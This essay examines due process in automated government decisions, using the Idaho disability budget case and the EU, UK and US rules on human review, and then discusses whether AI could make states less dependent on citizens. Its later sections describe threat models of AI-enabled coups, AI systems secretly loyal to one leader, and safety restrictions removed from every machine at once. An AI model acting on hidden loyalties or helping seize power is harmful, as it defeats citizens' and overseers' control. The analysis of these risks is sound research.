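A 2016 case shows how the test works when software sets the amount. Idaho pays for care at home for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities who would otherwise qualify for an institution. An assessor records each person's needs on a form, and a program turns the answers into a yearly budget. It started one woman's budget at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, then made further adjustments. When the state cut budgets in 2011, some recipients sued.

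Winmill found in *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong* that the program was unreliable. The state had collected 3,512 records to build it but could use only 733, mostly because of errors and missing data. The state knew the program needed recalculating every year but had not done so. Officials themselves estimated that the program gave 10% to 15% of participants too little, which would be 360 to 540 people.

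Idaho once let an official reconsider the program's figure, and 62% of the budgets reconsidered rose. The state then abolished this step. The 62% overstates the program's error rate, since people are more likely to ask for reconsideration when their budget looks wrong. Powell had been wary of such figures for the same reason. In Eldridge's case, officials later reversed 58.6% or 3.3% of decisions, depending on which cases one counted.

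When a department with a savings target drops a step like this, it saves both the reviewer's time and the higher payments. Under the Mathews test, the state can count the reviewer's time as a burden, but the safeguard exists to prevent people from being underpaid.

Winmill ruled that the program and the appeals process both violated due process. He ordered the state to define the vague "health and safety" standard used to decide appeals, give reasons when it refused an increase, and make sure each participant had a competent person to help. He reasoned that written standards would cost something but would also make hearings quicker.

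The ruling came almost five years after the cuts. An earlier court order had restored the old budgets while the case continued, which limited the harm from the delay. But according to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), lawyers had advised against testing or improving the tool during the litigation. Winmill also awarded the plaintiffs $400,234 in legal fees for the first four years. At $60 an hour, that sum would have paid for almost two hours of review per participant.

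### The main rules on automated decisions

Due process applies to any method of decision, on paper or by computer. Several newer rules deal specifically with automated decisions or AI.

| Rule | Applies to | What people must do | Who pays | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the GDPR | Companies and public bodies in the EU | Usually, review a fully automated decision if the person asks | The body that decides | May 2018 |
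| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | Be able to understand, override and stop the system | The maker for the design, the user for the staff | December 2027 for most government uses |
| US memo M-25-21 | High-impact AI in federal agencies | Test, monitor and oversee the system, and hear appeals "when appropriate" | The agency | April 2026 |
| British Act of 2025 | Companies and public bodies in Britain | Review a fully automated decision if the person asks | The body that decides | February 2026 |

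Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone, if those decisions have legal effects or affect them in a similarly serious way. This covers old programs that follow simple rules as well as AI. The right does not apply if the person has explicitly consented, if the decision is necessary for a contract, or if a law authorises it with suitable protections. The last exception matters most for governments, because those with a majority in parliament can usually pass the law they need, as New Zealand's did for its benefit reviews.

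In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice broadened Article 22. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If a welfare office almost always follows a risk score, that score could also count as an automated decision, even if an official signs every letter.

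Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, which include many used for benefits, policing and migration, to build them so that a person can understand their limits, notice when something goes wrong, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

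These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The EU published an amending law that July, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS's notice, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, gives the new date for most government uses as 2 December 2027. The duties were delayed because companies needed technical standards and guidelines that were not yet ready, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains, and not because public money was short.

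### Britain lets more software decide

Britain kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU and replaced it with the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The new rules apply only to decisions made from 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026). An organisation may now let software alone make a serious decision without fitting into one of the old exceptions, as long as it tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene.

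The change is probably smaller for public bodies than for companies, because public bodies could already automate a decision if a law authorised it. They now need that authority only if the decision relies on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Decisions about disability benefits, for example, therefore stay under tighter rules than decisions about help with rent.

Saving money is part of the attraction of automated decisions. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment by the data protection regulator, cites an official estimate that algorithms for finding fraud in Universal Credit could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31. It also warns that when automated decisions go wrong, the people affected often bear the costs.

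Budget pressure doesn't seem to be the main reason governments have loosened their rules on AI. *Governing AI Decision-Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025) compares policy documents from the United States, the EU and China and finds that all three have relaxed their approach since 2024, mostly because they put innovation ahead of precaution.

### When does a human reviewer count?

The safeguards in British and EU law apply only to decisions that software makes alone. An agency that adds a reviewer no longer has to provide them, as long as the reviewer has a real part in the decision. The 2025 Act therefore defines a fully automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement".

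The cost of complying depends heavily on the word "meaningful". Suppose an agency makes a million decisions a year and its officials cost $60 an hour. It has three options:

- An official spends five minutes on every case, which costs $5 million.
- The software decides, and 3% of people ask for a review that takes half an hour, which costs $900,000.
- An official spends ten seconds approving each case, which costs about $170,000.

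The ten-second approval is the cheapest option and gives people the least, since they get neither a real review nor a right to ask for one. It should also be illegal. The ICO, the regulator, insists in *Meaningful human involvement* that the person's part must be active and "not just a token gesture". Chambers adds in *What Does the ICO's Warning Against Automated Decision-Making Mean for AI Recruitment* that the reviewer must be able to change the outcome before it takes effect. But claimants can't see how long anyone spent on their file, so they will rarely know they have grounds to complain.

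When a case reaches them, courts can examine whether a human reviewer had any real influence on a decision. An appeal court in Amsterdam ruled that Uber had dismissed drivers without meaningful human input, according to Computer Weekly's opinion article *Everything, everywhere, all at once*. Uber's staff had signed off the dismissals but didn't necessarily know enough to change the software's result, and the drivers could not appeal. The article also describes a British tool that helps officials decide claims for a sickness benefit. The Department for Work and Pensions has acknowledged in its risk assessment that staff might simply accept the tool's suggestion.

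The 2025 Act lets a minister define, by regulation, what counts as meaningful involvement, if Parliament approves. A minister could require that reviewers have enough time and training, or could accept a very brief check. The Act already has a weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions are not fully automated if a person has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, even if the person doesn't take it.

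### The American memo and its exits

Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, told agencies in memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), that AI counts as high-impact if its output is a main basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. This applies whether or not a human oversees the AI, so an agency can't avoid the rules by adding a nominal reviewer. Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, have someone independent review an impact assessment, train the operators and monitor the results. They had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system.

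The memo does not cover national security systems or programs that only follow rules written by people, so a system like Robodebt could fall outside it. It also creates no rights for the public, so someone whose benefit an agency wrongly stopped can't sue the agency for skipping the testing. They would have to rely on due process or another law.

An agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement if meeting it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency that has lost its testers might argue that testing has become such an impediment. It would have to publish a summary of the waiver and renew it every year, which should discourage casual waivers. The National Archives will grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

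An agency can avoid the requirements more easily by running a small, temporary pilot, which is exempt, or by deciding that a system isn't high-impact after all. If the memo presumes that type of system to be high-impact, an official has to explain the decision in writing to the chief AI officer, according to *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from OPM, the government's personnel office.

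Agencies seem to have used reclassification more than waivers. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their compliance in April 2026 and found few waivers in use, one of them at the Department of Energy (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). That department had also reclassified two office assistants as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency had done the same with a records system. These decisions may well be correct, since an assistant that drafts emails rarely determines anyone's rights.

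The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its high-impact systems in use and withdrawn four others. NASA had only one such system but had not finished its independent review, and the State Department listed no appeals process for its two high-impact systems. The departments of Justice, Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security had not published updated lists.

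### Does compliance depend on budgets?

FedScoop did not compare agencies' compliance with their budgets or staff numbers, and a rough comparison with the federal staff cuts shows no simple link. Homeland Security had lost hardly any staff, yet it was among the departments without an updated list. A partial government shutdown had limited its work for more than 50 days, which is a different kind of budget problem. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the shutdown was no excuse, because agencies had known about the deadline for a year.

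Publishing a list is also a poor measure of oversight, because an agency can fill in every field and still have too few people to act on problems found through monitoring. A better study would compare how many staff each agency assigns to testing and appeals before and after a budget cut, and check whether those staff still find errors.

There is clearer evidence that legal duties can come without the money to carry them out. Vought told agencies to "allocate appropriate resources" to the work, but within months the IRS team that governs AI had lost most of its capacity. Idaho gave people a right to appeal against their budgets, but it had stopped paying their care coordinators for advocacy in 2009. One coordinator testified that an appeal took hours to prepare, that the hearing usually lasted two to four hours, and that none of her clients could manage it without help. Almost 39% of participants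 had no legal guardian.

A lack of staff can itself become a due process problem. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) analyses Holmes v. Knodell, an American case about food aid in which people faced long telephone waits and could not reach staff. No single rule was obviously unlawful. The unfairness came from how the whole system worked, which the paper calls "emergent arbitrariness". This makes a remedy harder to design. A judge can order an agency to delete a bad formula, but shortening a telephone queue usually takes more staff or fewer calls, and legislators control most of the money for that.

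### Should the law require human review?

The best argument for mandatory review is that many people never appeal, and those who most need help are often the least able to. A right to human intervention on request does little for someone who can't read the decision letter. Mandatory review also stops an agency from quietly cutting reviewers to meet a savings target, because the agency would have to break the law or ask parliament to change it.

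Delay is a serious objection to requiring human review. Suppose an office receives 30,000 new claims a year and must have a person check each one, but its reviewers can check only 27,000. After a year, 3,000 claims are waiting, and a new claimant waits about 40 days. If the software would have approved most of these claims correctly, the review has mainly delayed payments to people who were entitled to them. Officials also catch fewer errors as their caseloads grow, so the review may provide little protection.

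Caputo would rather put the effort into testing whole systems, since a court that corrects an algorithm corrects it for every later case. Caputo also proposes using AI to write individual explanations in place of standard refusal letters, so people know what evidence they need for an appeal. This would help with many errors, though a clear explanation doesn't give an Idaho claimant someone to prepare the case.

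Software could also help choose which cases need a person. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for American food aid. In the simulation, an AI system screens every case before payment and points out specific problems to staff, who are assumed to correct 80% of the real errors they look at. If staff can't check every warning, the agency must decide which to check first, and an agency short of money would be tempted to start with overpayments.

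A law could give reviewers more time per case by requiring review only before a decision that goes against the person. If one decision in five is a refusal or a cut, an agency could spend 25 minutes on each of these in the time it would take to spend five minutes on every case. Approvals would go out immediately. The law would have to define an adverse decision broadly, though, to cover cases like Idaho's, where software approved people for budgets that were too small. Some wrong approvals would also get through and lead to demands for repayment later.

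The law can also determine who pays when reviewers fall behind. If an existing benefit continues until an official has looked at the case, a shortage of reviewers costs the government money, which gives a finance ministry a reason to hire more. If the benefit stops automatically, as it did for thousands of New Zealanders whose forms nobody had processed, claimants lose the money instead. Continuing benefits until review means paying some people who are no longer entitled, which worried Powell in 1976. Whether this takes money from others depends on whether the government responds to the extra cost by hiring more reviewers, raising taxes or lowering benefits.

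## Could saving on staff make governments less dependent on their citizens?

A legal requirement to keep human reviewers protects people only as long as the government obeys the law. Some researchers think governments obey the law partly because they need their citizens as soldiers, officials and taxpayers. If AI did much of the work of soldiers and officials and produced much of the income that a state taxes, governments would need their citizens less.

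### The argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, distinguish two ways in which citizens keep a state working in their interest. Citizens can vote and protest, and the state also depends on their work and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence may matter more than voting, and that people overlook it because no state has ever managed without it. Their argument about states has roughly four steps:

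1. States need large numbers of people to fight, run offices and pay taxes.
2. This need gives people influence, including the power to refuse orders.
3. As AI gets cheaper, governments replace people with it, one saving at a time.
4. No single saving looks like a transfer of power, so nobody stops the process.

If all four are true, a country could keep its elections and laws while its rulers have less and less reason to care what citizens want. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people enjoy low crime and efficient services but have little say, and a worse one, in which they lose basic freedoms.

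A government can cut its staff in very small steps. Suppose a tax office replaces 3% of its remaining staff with software every year. After twenty years, an office that began with 1,000 officials would have about 540, even though no minister who approved one of these savings was deciding to halve it.

In this account, governments would turn to AI to save money and for fear of falling behind rival states. Rulers might also prefer software because it doesn't take bribes or object to orders on principle.

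Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, worry about a faster version of this problem, in which a head of state, a military official or the head of an AI company uses advanced AI to seize power. They point out that even dictators now rely on soldiers and civil servants. AI systems could instead be loyal to one leader, openly or secretly, or only a few people might have access to the most capable systems. Budget savings would not cause such a coup, but if a government had already replaced many of its staff with AI, fewer people would be in a position to refuse to take part.

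So far, staff cuts have mostly spared the people whose refusal to obey would matter most in a coup. The Dutch job cuts exempt police and defence, New Zealand wants to spend some of its savings on both, and the American administration wants more soldiers. But armed forces are buying autonomous weapons mainly for reasons other than saving on pay, so a state could end up needing fewer soldiers even without budget pressure.

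### Did states give rights to the people they needed?

Many countries extended the vote during or soon after major wars. *War and Endogenous Democracy*, a theoretical paper from 2008, explains this as a bargain in which citizens in a mass army fight well only if the state gives them something in return. Aidt and Jensen (2014) found stronger evidence for another cause, the threat of revolution. Between 1820 and 1938, European governments tended to extend the vote when revolutions in neighbouring countries made one at home seem more likely.

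Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested the bargain with data going back to 1817. They looked at countries where some men still couldn't vote, and estimated the chance that the country would extend the vote to more of them in a given year:

| | In peacetime | During a war |
|---|---|---|
| Without conscription | About 1.5% | About 1.5% |
| With conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

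The estimates are based on only 47 extensions of the vote, but they held up in several other versions of the analysis. States rarely conscripted women, and conscription had no measurable effect on women's right to vote, which makes it less likely that some general trend explains the result. Conscription also had no measurable effect on whether a country became a democracy.

States therefore seem to have rewarded people for risking their lives more than for being useful. That weakens the second step of the argument, because most soldiers in rich democracies today are volunteers who are not at war. Any influence citizens have there probably doesn't come mainly from the army's need for them.

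People also kept these rights after the need had passed. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting young men to fight in Vietnam. It ended the draft two years later and left the voting age at 18. But no state has yet been able to do without its citizens as soldiers, workers and taxpayers all at once, so there is no direct historical test of whether people would keep their rights in that case.

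The best evidence on taxation comes from Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* examines a campaign that collected property tax in randomly chosen neighbourhoods, where most people had never paid a formal tax. Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods became about 5 percentage points (31%) more likely to attend town hall meetings or submit evaluations of the government, although only 11.6% of owners there paid the tax. The study shows that people demand more of a state that taxes them, but it does not show that the state gives them more in return.

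Oil-rich states offer a test of the opposite case, since their governments can live largely on oil income. Kulveit and colleagues cite these "rentier states" as a sign of what could happen if AI companies paid most of the tax. Many studies have found that oil-rich dictatorships are less likely to become democracies. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over a much longer period, from 1800 to 2006, and found no such effect. Andersen and Ross replied that foreign companies kept much of the oil income in many of these countries before the 1970s, so two centuries of data could hide an effect that began when governments took over that income.

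Even if oil helps dictators stay in power, it hasn't made every democracy less democratic. Norway had been a democracy for decades before it found oil, and it remains one.

### Soldiers and officials who refuse

Some attempts to seize power have failed because officials, workers or soldiers refused to cooperate. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp and rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared a new government. Senior officials would not work for him, the central bank would not release money without a valid signature, and a general strike shut down the city. Kapp gave up after four days. In the early 1960s French conscripts refused to follow officers who rebelled against President Charles de Gaulle.

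In a more recent case, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and ordered troops to drag lawmakers out of parliament, according to I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*. Lawmakers forced their way past the soldiers and voted the decree down (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and martial law ended after six hours. The Constitutional Court, which later removed Yoon, found that parliament could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders passively. The soldiers and police helped make the vote possible by working slowly, without openly disobeying.

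Soldiers can refuse orders, but they often obey. Chile's military overthrew its elected government in 1973 with the help of conscripts, and Ingesson and colleagues found that democracies with conscript armies had just as many coups as others. Conscripts may support a coup, and those who don't will find it hard to organise a joint refusal inside an army. Ingesson and colleagues think the attitudes of professional officers matter more. If so, an army could replace many ordinary soldiers without losing much of this check, as long as it kept a broad officer corps whose agreement was still needed.

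The threat of punishment gives officers a further reason to refuse. The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026) reports that a Seoul court sentenced five former commanders to between 9 and 18 years for their part in Yoon's martial law attempt. They had sent troops to parliament and the election commission and organised teams to arrest politicians. The threat of prison cannot deter a drone, although a court can still punish the person who launched it.

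Designers could also build AI systems that refuse to help anyone stage a coup, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend. Such a system might refuse more reliably than a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier. But one team could remove the restriction from every machine at once, whereas a general planning a coup has to persuade each unit.

Officials can also use their power to obstruct legitimate policy. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine black students out of a school in Little Rock, although a federal court had ordered the school to admit them. President Eisenhower took command of the Guard and sent paratroopers to escort the students inside. The students' rights depended on soldiers obeying an order that many white residents hated. Software that applied the law to everyone would have helped them, just as standard rules helped Dutch students whose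 grants had depended on one official's opinions. Reliance on staff is therefore more valuable as a safeguard when a leader breaks the constitution than in ordinary administration, where it works poorly.

### If wages shrink, so do wage taxes

When AI does more of the work, a larger share of income goes to the owners of AI and machines instead of workers. Most European states tax wages more heavily than income from capital, so this shift makes their tax receipts grow more slowly than the economy. The resulting budget gap gives finance ministries another reason to replace officials with AI.

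*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models the effects of automation in the European Union. In its main scenario, machines take over another 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services. The economy grows by 12%, wages rise by 2.8% and income from capital rises by 23%. The table applies those growth rates, and the paper's tax rates of about 37% on wages and 20% on capital income, to a country that starts with 100 units of income, half of it wages.

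| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 50 | 51.4 |
| Income from capital | 50 | 61.5 |
| Tax on wages | 18.5 | 19.0 |
| Tax on capital | 10 | 12.3 |
| Tax as a share of income | 28.5% | 27.7% |

The state collects more money than before, but its revenue grows more slowly than the economy, while citizens want more health care and schooling as they get richer. In the full model, the budget deficit grows by 0.87% of the economy's output. Cost disease accounts for less than 0.1 percentage points of that increase, and the weaker tax base accounts for the rest.

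The increase in the deficit depends on the government meeting all of that demand by providing 11.3% more public services. It could provide 7.3% more without a larger deficit. If it provided no more than before, the deficit would shrink by 1.54% of output. Pensions and benefits that rise only with prices or wages would also offset the increase, because they would grow more slowly than the economy.

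Automating government offices doesn't solve the problem in this model. If public services automate as fast as the private sector, each service becomes cheaper, but the extra income goes to lightly taxed capital and people want more services. The deficit then grows by 0.92%, compared with 0.83% if public services don't automate. A treasury gains from automating its offices only if it limits the growth of services.

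The model takes the pace of automation as given, so it assumes rather than tests the last link in the loop, from a larger deficit to more automation. The record of the IRS and Social Security suggests that a deficit leads to staff cuts and ambitious plans sooner than to working software. The loop would also be weaker in some countries. In the main scenario, the deficit grows by 1.43% of output in Slovakia but by only 0.41% in Luxembourg. The Netherlands also has one of the smallest increases, despite its large job cuts, because it taxes wages and capital at similar rates.

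Who owns the machines makes a bigger difference. If foreign investors own all the new machines and pay tax only in their home countries, the European deficit grows by 2.9% of output, even if public services don't grow. That is a realistic worry for countries that buy most of their AI from American companies.

### Can governments tax something else?

Governments can cover the 0.87% by taxing capital more, at least for a while. In the simplified example, raising the tax on capital from 20% to just under 22% would be enough, as long as investors didn't move their money elsewhere. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) warns that investors might do so, and that countries would need to coordinate.

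In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) consider a more distant future in which machines can do nearly all valuable work. They show that the most a state can raise from taxing wages, as a share of output, falls towards zero as wages do. They recommend taxing consumption instead, including people's own use of AI services, because a consumption tax applies to everyone's spending, however they earned the money. Later, if AI systems themselves used up much of the economy's output, the state would have to tax AI capital directly. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly rate is about 4%, a common estimate of how much more people value having something now than a year later.

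Faster growth could also ease the pressure. Dynan and colleagues estimate that if AI raised American productivity growth by half a percentage point a year, federal debt in thirty years would be lower by 39% of the country's annual output. In a more extreme scenario, where growth rises by a full point but all the gains go to wealthy owners of capital, debt would be lower by 49% of annual output, or by 94% if the gains also went to high-paid workers. But most of the improvement in the milder scenario comes from spending growing more slowly than the economy, and American governments have usually let most kinds of spending keep up.

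These remedies protect the state's income, but some of them could make it less dependent on its citizens. ICTD, a research centre on taxation, notes that people hardly notice taxes included in prices and cites early evidence that such taxes lead to fewer demands on the government. A state that lived on taxes from a few AI companies would have more reason to listen to those companies. Public ownership of AI companies would give citizens a direct claim on the income, and Dynan and colleagues think it would be harder to reverse than a tax rate. But the state would then resemble one that lives on oil income, and much would depend on who controlled the money. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that a higher tax on capital reduces inequality in the short run if the state distributes the money equally to everyone, but increases it if the money subsidises AI.

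### Would courts and voters stop it?

Elections, courts and the press also restrain governments, and they don't depend on officials refusing orders. Lawyers and judges ended Robodebt, and the childcare affair brought down a Dutch cabinet, although no staff rebellion stopped either scheme. South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously rejected Yoon's claim that judges could not review martial law, according to USALI's *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*.

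These restraints can be slow, as with Robodebt, which ran for four years. They also need people to carry out the rulings. A court can remove a president because officials then stop taking his orders, so a state with very few officials would depend heavily on whoever controlled its software. Kulveit and colleagues add that politicians might come to rely on AI to draft laws and tell them what the law is, while elections continued as usual.

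Another objection, made in the 2026 critique *Why do we need social singularity?*, is that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. AI has kept improving quickly, but many agencies have struggled to turn it into working systems. Slow adoption by government would give voters more time to object.

Voters might well object. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) ran an experiment with 1,198 people in Britain. Each person read short descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare claims and bail decisions. In some, officials did the work. In others, AI did it with clear benefits. A third group described the same benefits but added a warning, for example that the state would lose its own expertise and become dependent on AI.

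When people read only about the benefits, their trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71 points, but so did their sense that people were losing control. Among those warned about dependence, trust fell below its level for human officials, and 81.6% felt a loss of control, compared with 45.4% of those who read about officials. Between 65.6% and 70.5% wanted the state to use less AI, depending on the warning.

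The experiment measured first reactions to a paragraph on a screen, and a warning people read minutes before answering will have more effect than one they heard last year. It also can't show whether anyone would change their vote. But it helps explain how the process could go unnoticed. People notice faster service immediately, while the loss of expertise becomes obvious only when something goes wrong, and few governments will publicize it.

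### What would make it hard to reverse?

If voters object late, the state may no longer be able to do the work without AI. The loss of skilled staff is probably the biggest obstacle to going back. Suppose an agency replaces 450 of its 500 caseworkers and later wants to restore its staff. If training takes two years and each experienced caseworker can train two others at a time, the agency will have 150 caseworkers after two years, 450 after four and all 500 only after six. If it had kept no caseworkers, it would have nobody to train new ones. These numbers are invented, but the IRS had a similar problem when only a third of the former employees it invited back returned.

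Closed offices add to the delay, because the agency has to find buildings and people in towns it left years earlier. Its records may also be in a form that only the software can use. Wuttke and colleagues add that a ministry that has spent heavily on a system will be reluctant to abandon it.

A state can find it easier to stop relying on a supplier if it has its own engineers. The Census Bureau, for example, built machines to replace Hollerith's. Few governments could build their own version of today's best AI models, but governments can write contracts that let them switch suppliers. They can also use published models that anyone can run, although these are some months behind the best.

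An agency can also pay to keep some of its skills. At $60 an hour and 1,500 hours a year each, 50 caseworkers who keep deciding cases by hand would cost about $4.5 million a year. They could do the random checks on the software and train others if the agency had to return to human decisions. But they would seem redundant to a finance ministry looking for more savings, because software already does the same job.
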